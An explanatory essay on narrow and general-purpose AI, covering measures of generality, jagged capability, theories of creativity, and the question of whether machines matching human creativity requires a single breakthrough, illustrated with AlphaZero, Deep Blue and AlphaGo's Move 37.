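# Narrow and General-Purpose AI, and Whether Machine Creativity Needs a Breakthrough

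## Narrow and general-purpose capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. Researchers call Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, narrow because it plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers call it general-purpose because the same network can play chess, write a sonnet and prove a theorem. The distinction matters to the old question of whether machines will match the best human writers, artists and scientists, because many people expect such work to need a general intelligence that nobody has yet invented.

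A narrow system is competent in only a single domain or task, however strong it is there. A general-purpose system is a single trained system that performs many kinds of task, including some that nobody built it for. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, makes nearly the same distinction and classes chess programs and image-recognition software as narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion, meaning a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Authors disagree about which tasks count and which people the system should be compared with.

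A general-purpose method is a way of training AI systems that works in many domains, even if each system it produces is narrow. A breakthrough is a new idea or method that raises capability across many domains and that more computing power, data or engineering alone would not have produced. Scaling means improving systems by applying known methods with more computing power, data or training.

### AlphaZero: a general method with narrow results

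DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero shows why these terms need separating. Earlier strong chess programs relied on knowledge that people put in by hand. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features such as material and pawn structure, and it searched about 70 million positions a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero was given only the rules of the game.

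A neural network replaces the hand-built features. It takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses those numbers to explore promising sequences of moves and choose one to play. Starting from random play, the program plays many games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better targets to learn from.

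The program overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. It overtook the champion program Elmo at shogi, or Japanese chess, after less than two hours, and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program, at Go after eight. The fully trained versions then played 100-game matches. They won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and beat AlphaGo Zero, their immediate predecessor at Go, by 60 to 40.

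Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random noise that makes the program try unfamiliar moves. But they trained a separate network for each game, so the one that beat Stockfish cannot play Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning and games, credits AlphaZero with the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. In the vocabulary above, the method is general, but each trained network is a narrow system.

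There are arguments for and against calling AlphaZero a breakthrough too. In favour, more computing power spent on Stockfish's hand-built features would not have produced a program that taught itself Go. Against, three board games with fixed rules and a clear result are hardly many domains, and AlphaZero also relied heavily on computing power, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its practice games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about the original AlphaGo, which depended on new algorithms but also on vastly more computation than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When a new idea is introduced alongside a large increase in computing power, it takes some judgment to decide which was responsible for the advance.

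### The argument in four premises

People often use the distinction between narrow and general systems to argue for a prediction about creativity (roughly, making things that are both new and valuable). The argument has four premises.

1. The best human creativity rests on a general ability. Evidence that outstanding poets, composers and mathematicians each depend on abilities peculiar to their own field would refute this.
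2. Narrow systems therefore cannot match it. A system confined to one domain would refute this by producing work there that ranks with the best human creative work.
3. Today's general-purpose systems lack that ability, and scaling will not supply it. A current model, or a larger successor built by known methods, would refute this by doing such work in several fields.
4. What is missing is one thing, which will arrive as a breakthrough. A gap that closed bit by bit, through several unrelated advances, would refute this.

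The conclusion is that machines will match human creativity only after a single breakthrough in general-purpose AI, so forecasting one means forecasting the other. The four-premise version of the argument is a reconstruction from several authors, who argue for different parts of it.

Premise 2 begins with "therefore", but it does not follow from premise 1. People might write fugues by means of a general ability while a machine writes equally good ones some other way. Chess, for example, is mentally demanding for people, yet programs can largely reduce it to brute-force search, as *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) notes. Premise 2 follows only if we also assume that whatever depends on a general ability in people must depend on one in machines too. Premise 4 can fail separately, because machines might need generality to be creative but acquire it in stages, with no single event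 to date.

### Measuring generality

Whether today's systems lack a general ability is hard to argue about until someone says how general a given system is. Legg and Hutter offered the most ambitious answer, a formula meant to cover any machine whatever. They began with the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they wrote it as follows:

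$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the agent, which is any system that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Each $\mu$ is an environment that supplies those observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a game of guessing coin tosses. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The $\sum$ adds up the results over every environment in $E$, and the total, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

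The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because weight cannot be spread evenly over infinitely many environments. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits those four numbers equally well and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

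Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of a specialist. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but its universal intelligence is very low, because chess has a small weight and the machine gets little reward in other environments, since it plays only chess. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help.

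No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so $K$ can only be approximated and nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, there is no special reason for the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and other weights could rank the same two agents in the opposite order.

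In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet treats skill as merely the output of intelligence. A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can produce a system with high skill at any number of tasks and almost no capacity for new ones. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what its makers built in), its experience (what it has practised or trained on), and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to acquire them.

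Some familiar results look less impressive when judged by learning efficiency. AlphaZero's four hours of chess training contained 300,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, which is over a billion positions. Children meet fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), and developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. So an LLM's wide range of skills is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense than the same range would be in a person. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The amount of text a machine learned from may not matter to someone who wants to know whether it can write a great novel.

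Neither measure gives a convenient label for an actual product. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, supplied one by grading performance and breadth separately. Its grid has six levels of performance and two columns for breadth. The percentiles in the grid refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

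| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software | People doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
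| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

Stockfish and AlphaFold are both in the bottom row of the narrow column. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues place it in that row because they judge that it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. Performing so well does not make either system more general.

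An LLM counts as a general system, but its performance level is harder to settle. Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 they judged that the leading models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were only at the Emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that systems from about 2024 were still at the Emerging level under this scheme.

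A 2026 model has a stronger claim to the Competent row. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures models against a well-educated adult, and it already gave OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. But it gave GPT-5 no marks for storing new memories, and Morris and colleagues regard the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite of generality. Whether a model qualifies also depends on which tasks make up "most", and Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open and declined to say what share of it a system must pass.

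*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no settled procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that the laboratory that wrote the scheme still makes those decisions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a more basic criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid's two columns make generality a yes-or-no property. They proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered.

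### Jagged capability

The uneven performance of LLMs strengthens the case for treating generality as a matter of degree. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged", a usage that Gans, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI assistance substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. In Gans's model, a system is highly competent in some regions of a space of tasks and error-prone in others. It can perform very well on average while its user has no easy way to tell whether the next question falls in an error-prone region, and a small change of wording or format may change whether the answer is correct.

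How difficult a task is for people is a poor guide to whether AI models will fail at it, and using a larger model or more reasoning does not reliably help. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects cases where larger models did worse than smaller ones on particular benchmarks, where more reasoning steps lowered accuracy, and where performance collapsed as problems became more complex.

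It is still unclear why this happens. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines a small artificial task with two layers. One layer computes sums from a board of records, and the other uses one of those sums to set the probabilities for the next board. A network that learned the upper layer learned the sums beneath it unevenly, and this unevenness explained part of its failures. LLMs might fail for the same reason, but the experiment cannot show that they do, and nobody knows the layers of an ordinary writing or reasoning task as exactly.

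Generality is a matter of degree, but jaggedness makes it hard to rank systems by how general they are. If abilities rose together, one could order systems along a line and argue about where general intelligence begins. But two systems may each succeed at 80 tasks out of 100 and fail at a different 20, in which case neither is simply more general than the other. Morris and colleagues note that people are uneven too, and nobody denies that people have general intelligence. It seems more useful to ask which abilities a system has and how strong each one is.

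Hendrycks and colleagues tried to do that with numbers. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they drew on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on test results. They score ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

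GPT-5 earned the full 10 points each in mathematics and in reading and writing, 9 in general knowledge, 7 in reasoning about novel problems and 6 in hearing. It earned 4 each in working memory, retrieval from long-term memory and vision, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing anything new in long-term memory. Of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4, 10 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored 0. The 43 points it missed were spread over eight of the ten abilities. This is some evidence against the idea that a single thing is missing, although one advance, for example in memory, might raise several scores at once.

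The total score may be misleading. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights because a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything from one session to the next, and it would be odd to call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the score. They also warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that accepts very long inputs can reread its notes instead of remembering, and a search tool can mask unreliable recall.

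Hendrycks and colleagues published a list of tasks with no fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system, but different graders may reach different totals. The 57% is GPT-5's score, not that of later models.

Google DeepMind has since moved towards profiles as well. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They propose to test AI systems on each faculty with private tasks and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They think a system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. They illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and admit that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

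Two of their decisions matter to the argument about creativity. First, they assess a system together with its built-in tools, so an LLM with access to a chess engine would presumably get credit for the engine's chess, and a narrow system could become part of a general-purpose one. Second, they leave creativity off the list of faculties because judgments of quality are subjective and vary by field. They would test only its components, such as flexible thinking and knowledge of the world.

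### AI-complete tasks

Long before these schemes, computer scientists used the informal label "AI-complete" for tasks that seemed to need general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in the theory of computation, where a fast method for any one problem would give a fast method for all the others. Erik Mueller wrote in a 1987 dissertation that, similarly, anyone who solved one AI-complete problem could solve them all.

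Nobody proved that the problems called "AI-complete" require general intelligence, because complexity theory deals with formally stated problems and "understand natural language" is not one. The label rested on experience with expert systems, the rule-based programs popular in the 1980s, which did well within their original purpose but failed outside it because they lacked common-sense knowledge. Until about 2013, the usual list included computer vision, natural language understanding, and coping with unexpected circumstances in any real-world problem. Some people also included machine translation.

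AI has since become good at some of the tasks on that list without becoming good at the rest. Translation is now an ordinary ability of LLMs. Image recognition has become a common example of narrow AI, and *Keep the Future Human* uses it as one. GPT-5 could translate, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 2 points out of 4 for visual perception and none for visual reasoning. Coping with the unexpected in the physical world remains even harder. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

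A defender of the label can reply that machines have solved only restricted versions of the old problems, such as sorting photographs into categories rather than seeing, or translating contracts adequately rather than translating poems. This reply has some merit, and the vision scores support it. But it can't be tested if the standard for solving a problem rises each time a machine meets it. The label also rested on the assumption that a task which requires general ability in people must require it in machines. This proved wrong for image recognition, and premise 2 depends on it being right for creative work.

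## What matching human creativity means

Testing premise 2 requires deciding which work counts as creative. Many psychologists and philosophers use the "standard definition" that Runco and Jaeger set out in a 2012 article. It requires work to be both original, meaning new or unusual, and effective, meaning useful or suited to its purpose. A page of random letters is original but useless, and a photocopy of a good poem is effective but unoriginal, so neither is creative. Kim and Runco write in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the 2012 article is still the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*, although researchers have struggled to turn its definition into a score.

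*Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) mentions a list of more than 100 proposed definitions of creativity. Some theorists speak of effectiveness rather than goodness because people can be creative in designing instruments of torture. Others would drop the goodness condition altogether because being first is sometimes the whole achievement in visual art.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds that a creative idea or object must be surprising as well as new and valuable. A pleasant landscape in a familiar style may be new and valuable without surprising anyone. The US Patent Office similarly requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious.

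Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody else has had it before either. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. Boden would hesitate to call it that only if an adult had steered the conversation and supplied parts of the comparison.

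Large language models raise both worries. A model trained on most of the web has almost certainly processed *Macbeth*, so the same comparison from an LLM may be recall. A user can also put much of the idea into the prompt, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a strong correlation between the creativity of prompts and outputs. It is usually easier to show that an idea was new to a person than that it was new to the world. For an LLM, newness to the world may be easier to show, because anyone can search for earlier publications but it is hard to establish what a model took from its training text.

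### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In *Three Types of Creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy gives the example of Philip Glass, who built his minimalist music on ideas he had learned from working with Ravi Shankar.

Exploratory creativity means searching what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking whose rules its users mostly accept, such as tonal harmony or a branch of mathematics. Du Sautoy's example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathematicians began with four axioms and spent 150 years working out every such group the axioms allow. One of these groups, the Monster, has more symmetries than the Earth has atoms.

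Transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of its rules, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Boden (1994), in *Creativity*, uses the history of Western harmony as an example. Composers spent centuries moving further and further from a piece's home key, and then Schoenberg dropped the requirement to have one.

Boden counts exploration as real creativity, though people often reserve the term for transformation. She thinks Mozart's greatness lay in exploring existing musical styles and that he was no great transformer. Du Sautoy reports that she attributes 97% of human creativity to exploration. The boundary between exploration and transformation is also blurred. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something the old rules excluded, so someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. The claim that machines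 can explore but never transform depends on that judgment.

The order of difficulty for machines has been hard to predict. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, expected combination to be the hardest kind for AI, even though it is the easiest for people. A program could pair up ideas endlessly, but understanding why the knitting image works requires knowing that knitting can mend a sleeve and that sleep relieves a worried mind. No AI system at the time had as much of this knowledge as an adult does. LLMs have since acquired a great deal of it, and Franceschelli and Musolesi now count combination among the things AI systems can do.

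### Four standards for a match

Whether machines match human creativity depends on which humans they are compared with. They could be compared with the average person, working professionals, the best living practitioners, or a whole culture, which founds new genres and sciences over generations. Psychologists grade human work in a similar way. Kaufman and Beghetto's Four-C model, which Ismayilzada and colleagues describe, ranges from a child's experiments with Lego, through everyday ingenuity and professional work, to achievements such as Darwin's theory of evolution.

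Suppose a machine writes a sonnet about insomnia with a fresh central image, good enough for a respected poetry magazine. Suppose it also earns a doctorate's worth of credit by proving a theorem that classifies a new family of symmetries. Du Sautoy, who supervises such doctorates, says a candidate has to create mathematics that nobody has done before.

Both works are far better than what the average person produces. Most adults have never written a publishable sonnet, and hardly any have proved a new theorem. In mathematics, matching the average person is such a low standard that any correct new result would meet it, however dull.

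Each work also meets the professional standard, but a professional poet produces good poems repeatedly and throws away the failures. If the machine wrote 10,000 sonnets and an editor found the good one, the editor did part of the poet's job. Boden regarded this pruning as the real problem in combinational creativity. It is less of a problem for the theorem, because a machine can often check proofs and discard those that fail.

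The sonnet's success also depends on who judges it. Ismayilzada and colleagues note that non-experts tend to disagree with one another, and that even when they agree, their ratings correlate poorly with those of experts. The public could therefore rate a sonnet as equal to professional work while poetry editors rate it lower. The usual remedy is a panel of experts, which helps only if they do not know which poems a machine wrote.

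Neither work matches that of the best living poets and mathematicians. Magazines print many sonnets that nobody considers great, and a respectable doctoral theorem is a much smaller achievement than Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. A better sonnet might qualify, but people could take a long time to recognize how good it is. Van Gogh, for example, sold one painting in his lifetime. Mathematicians may also be slow to see the importance of a new idea, but they can agree on whether a solution to a famous problem is correct.

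Matching the creativity of a whole culture would require inventing forms like the sonnet, as well as writing within them. In mathematics, it would require inventing concepts like the group, as well as proving theorems about symmetry groups. Du Sautoy's example of such an invention is the square root of minus one. Mathematicians began to use it in the sixteenth century, although many of them believed it could not exist, and it turned out to be consistent with the rest of mathematics. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly ranks the invention of chess above any new move in it.

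But no individual human matches a whole culture either. Boden points out that people normally pick up their styles of thinking from a culture or peer group, and du Sautoy cites the musician Brian Eno's word "scenius" for the creative intelligence of a community. Faulting one AI system for not founding a new art means comparing it with many people working over many years. The AI pioneer Seymour Papert used to warn against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of declaring that AI has failed because it cannot do things that most people cannot do either. It would be fairer to compare a culture with a large population of AI systems that build on one another's work.

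### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

An older objection would rule out a match at any of these levels. In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but not built, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she adds that it could follow an analysis but could not anticipate truths.

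Lovelace denied that the Analytical Engine would be the origin of what it produced. She was not complaining that it was too narrow. Her *Notes by the Translator* contrasts it with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add, and says that the Analytical Engine's powers had no definite limit short of our knowledge of mathematical analysis. She thought it might even compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work on. If her objection is right, making a machine more general would not by itself make it creative.

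Turing (1950) gave several replies to Lovelace. The first was that she had good reason to doubt that the machines she knew of could originate anything, but this does not show that no machine could. The Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough speed and storage it could imitate any digital computer. So if some digital computer could originate ideas, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine could too.

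He then considered the claim that machines never do anything "really new". People cannot be certain that their own original work did more than develop what a teacher taught them or apply well-known principles. Dependence on earlier instruction therefore cannot be enough to disqualify machines, since it would disqualify people too, but this doesn't show that machines are original.

Turing's best-known reply to the objection is that machines often took him by surprise. His example is weak, because he admits that his surprise usually came from his own hasty calculations. It falls well short of the astonishment at a seemingly impossible idea that Boden associates with transformational creativity. But Turing also pointed out that the objection rests on a mistaken assumption, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The classification of finite simple groups, for example,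 follows from four axioms, yet it took generations of mathematicians to find.

Turing also proposed that engineers build something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. Developers now routinely build systems that learn, which considerably weakens Lovelace's objection. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, never told it which moves to play. Boden argues that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, which is different from what the programmer tells it to do.

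An experiment at the University of Sussex, which Boden describes, shows how far apart those can be. The researchers wanted to evolve an electronic oscillator, so they let a program make random changes to real circuits and keep the circuits that did best. The winning circuit was a primitive radio receiver, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. It depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in. The researchers had not considered that a circuit board could act as an aerial.

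### Product or process

The radio receiver also shows why some theorists refuse to judge creativity by results alone. It was new and surprising, and it worked as a way of producing oscillations, but nobody meant to make it. The philosopher Berys Gaut raises similar cases, which Ismayilzada and colleagues summarise. Movements of the Earth's crust produce beautiful and sometimes original diamonds, but nobody calls the movements creative. A person who knocks over some paints may accidentally produce a beautiful picture, but that isn't creative either. On this view, creativity requires an agent who intends to make something. Robert Weisberg goes further and defines creativity simply as intentional novelty.

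The other side judges the product. A reader can enjoy a poem, and a mathematician can use a theorem, without knowing how it came about. The diamond and paint examples are convincing, so process theorists have the better account of how we use the word "creative". But they have more trouble explaining why a missing intention should matter to someone who only wants to know what machines will be able to produce. Boden sets aside whether a computer could "really" be creative, which she considers a philosophical question with no clear answer, and asks whether its performance could at least appear creative.

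Franceschelli and Musolesi, who work on computational creativity, answer the two questions separately for LLM agents. An LLM agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or running a piece of code. The program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next prompt. Their paper makes a conceptual argument and contains no experiment.

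Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that agents are creative when judged by their outputs, though not at the highest level. In their view, agents can already combine ideas and explore an existing space of possibilities, but cannot transform that space. At each step, the LLM chooses a likely continuation based on patterns it learned from human text. An agent can write itself new tools, but the same LLM writes them, so the tools tend to fill gaps in the space instead of changing it. Agents therefore work between known examples (interpolation) or beyond them along the same lines (extrapolation). They do not add or drop a basic dimension of the problem (hyperpolation) or invent a new law to explain the evidence (creative abduction). When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 helped to derive a new formula in theoretical physics, it found a pattern in a series of simplified expressions and proposed a general rule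 for them, which Franceschelli and Musolesi regard as closer to extrapolation.

But this mechanism may not rule out creativity. A likely continuation of a long chain of reasoning can be a sentence that nobody has written before, and human composers also learn from existing music. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that later training has moved away from human patterns. They also concede that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. They expect to recognise it only when agents start to do things like founding an unprecedented artistic style or deriving a new geometry, so a record of such results would refute their view whatever the mechanism.

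On process, they find that agents have improved on plain LLMs, because they can evaluate and revise their own work and respond to their surroundings. Three gaps remain:

- Agents work on tasks that others set and have no interest of their own in them.
- They do not learn continually, since what happens in one session leaves no trace on the underlying LLM.
- They have no intentions.

Franceschelli and Musolesi connect all three gaps to a lack of consciousness.

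The gap in learning is the most likely to show in the work itself. An artist or scientist builds each project on the last, which would be difficult for a system that starts afresh every time. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same weakness when they scored GPT-5 at zero for storing new memories. Motivation may matter too, since people tend to produce more creative solutions when a task interests them. But if creativity requires conscious intention, no poem or theorem could show that a machine was creative, and a breakthrough in capability might not settle the question. The four-premise argument predicts what machines will produce, so it has to rely on the product standard.

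### What the four standards do to premise 1

Premise 1 holds that the best human creativity rests on a general ability. This is irrelevant if the standard is the average person, because a machine could write better sonnets than most adults however Shakespeare's mind worked. It matters little more if the standard is a professional, because the comparison is then with people in one line of work. A machine that reliably wrote publishable sonnets would match professional poets even if it could do nothing else.

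Premise 1 becomes a serious claim if the standard is the best living practitioners. Boden partly supports it, holding that creativity is an aspect of intelligence in general and draws on everyday abilities such as conceptual thinking, perception, memory and self-criticism. Outstanding work also often depends on knowledge from outside its field, as when Perelman settled a question about shapes with tools for studying how liquids flow over surfaces. But du Sautoy observes that some people seem creative in one field and not in another, which is why psychologists have looked for statistical evidence of a common ability. LLMs also already have a great deal of broad knowledge, which is not the same as a general ability.

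Premise 1 looks most plausible when the standard is a whole culture, because founding new arts and sciences involves every field. But a culture can get its breadth from many specialists. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé opened up a new area of chemistry by proposing that benzene is a ring, and Schoenberg did the same for atonal music. Neither needed the other's talent. The group might be general even if none of its members is, and a collection of different narrow systems could then be general too.

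## Creative results from narrow systems

Premise 2 is that narrow systems cannot match the best human creativity because they lack the general ability behind it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the same idea to chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that programs might one day beat everyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent programs that also played chess, not dedicated chess programs, and would be as temperamental as people. He imagined one of them turning down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He presented this as a personal opinion that he might revise.

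### Deep Blue and the chess forecast

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that IBM's engineers and chess advisers had built in. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, lists questions it could not answer, including whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, and even what checkmate is. It could only produce very good moves. One match does not prove that a program can beat anyone, but later engines such as Stockfish removed that doubt, and they cannot discuss poetry either.

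Davis was writing after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996. He already considered the forecast disproved, because a program built on very narrow principles could beat almost anyone. But he thought Kasparov's victory supported the idea behind the forecast. Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where the machine was weak and exploited the weakness. This ability to move to a higher-level view is a main theme of Hofstadter's book. Kasparov's loss in 1997 undermined the example. Davis had anticipated that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater creative and adaptive powers than one who cannot. He may be right about life in general, but in chess enough search made up for the lack of abstraction.

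Hofstadter later responded, "so what?" In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he complains that Deep Blue's success explains nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a board. This is a fair complaint from someone who studies the mind, but it concerns process rather than results, which are the subject of premise 2. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord responded differently in a 1998 article called "Chess Is Too Easy". According to the summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he accepted that computers might one day beat grandmasters regularly but denied that they would ever be the intellectual equals of people. Less than twenty years earlier, winning at chess had been taken as a sign of general intelligence.

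Still, Deep Blue is a better counterexample to Hofstadter's forecast than to premise 2, because a program might win by never making a mistake, without playing anything experts would call original. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a better test of premise 2.

### How AlphaGo found Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly $10^{360}$ possible sequences. No computer could examine more than a tiny fraction of them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo selected which ones to examine. It covers the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee a few months later had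 broadly the same design.

Given a board position, the policy network estimates how likely a strong human player would be to make each legal move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games between such players, and it learned to predict the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

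The value network predicts who will win from a given position. It was trained on one position from each of 30 million games that the improved copy played against itself. An earlier attempt used many positions from each human game, and the network memorised the results.

The tree search combines the two. It explores possible continuations from the current position by running many simulations, each with four steps:

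1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each turn until the simulation reaches a position that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Run the policy network on that position and store a probability for each legal move.
3. Evaluate the position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one quick game, played to the end by a faster and cruder policy.
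4. Go back up the path and update the average evaluation of every move along it.

The rule for choosing the most promising move in the first step is

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big( Q(s_t,a) + u(s_t,a) \big), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is a position and $a$ is a move. $Q$ is the average evaluation of the simulations that have passed through the move, $P$ is the probability the policy network gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term, $u$, is a bonus that favours moves a human would probably play, but it shrinks each time the search tries the move.

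Suppose the policy network gives an ordinary move a probability of 0.4 and a strange one a probability of 0.0001. The ordinary move starts with a bonus 4,000 times as large, so it gets nearly all the early simulations. After 3,999 visits, its bonus equals the untried strange move's. In the full formula, the bonuses also grow slowly with the total number of simulations, so the search eventually tries unlikely moves. If the positions that follow the strange move are rated highly, its $Q$ rises and the search returns to it more often. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

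In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Strong players usually avoided such a move so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Google reported that its data gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. That number measures how unconventional the move was, not how good it was. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high average evaluation to overcome such a low probability. AlphaGo had learned from human games what people would play, and its search found that this move did better.

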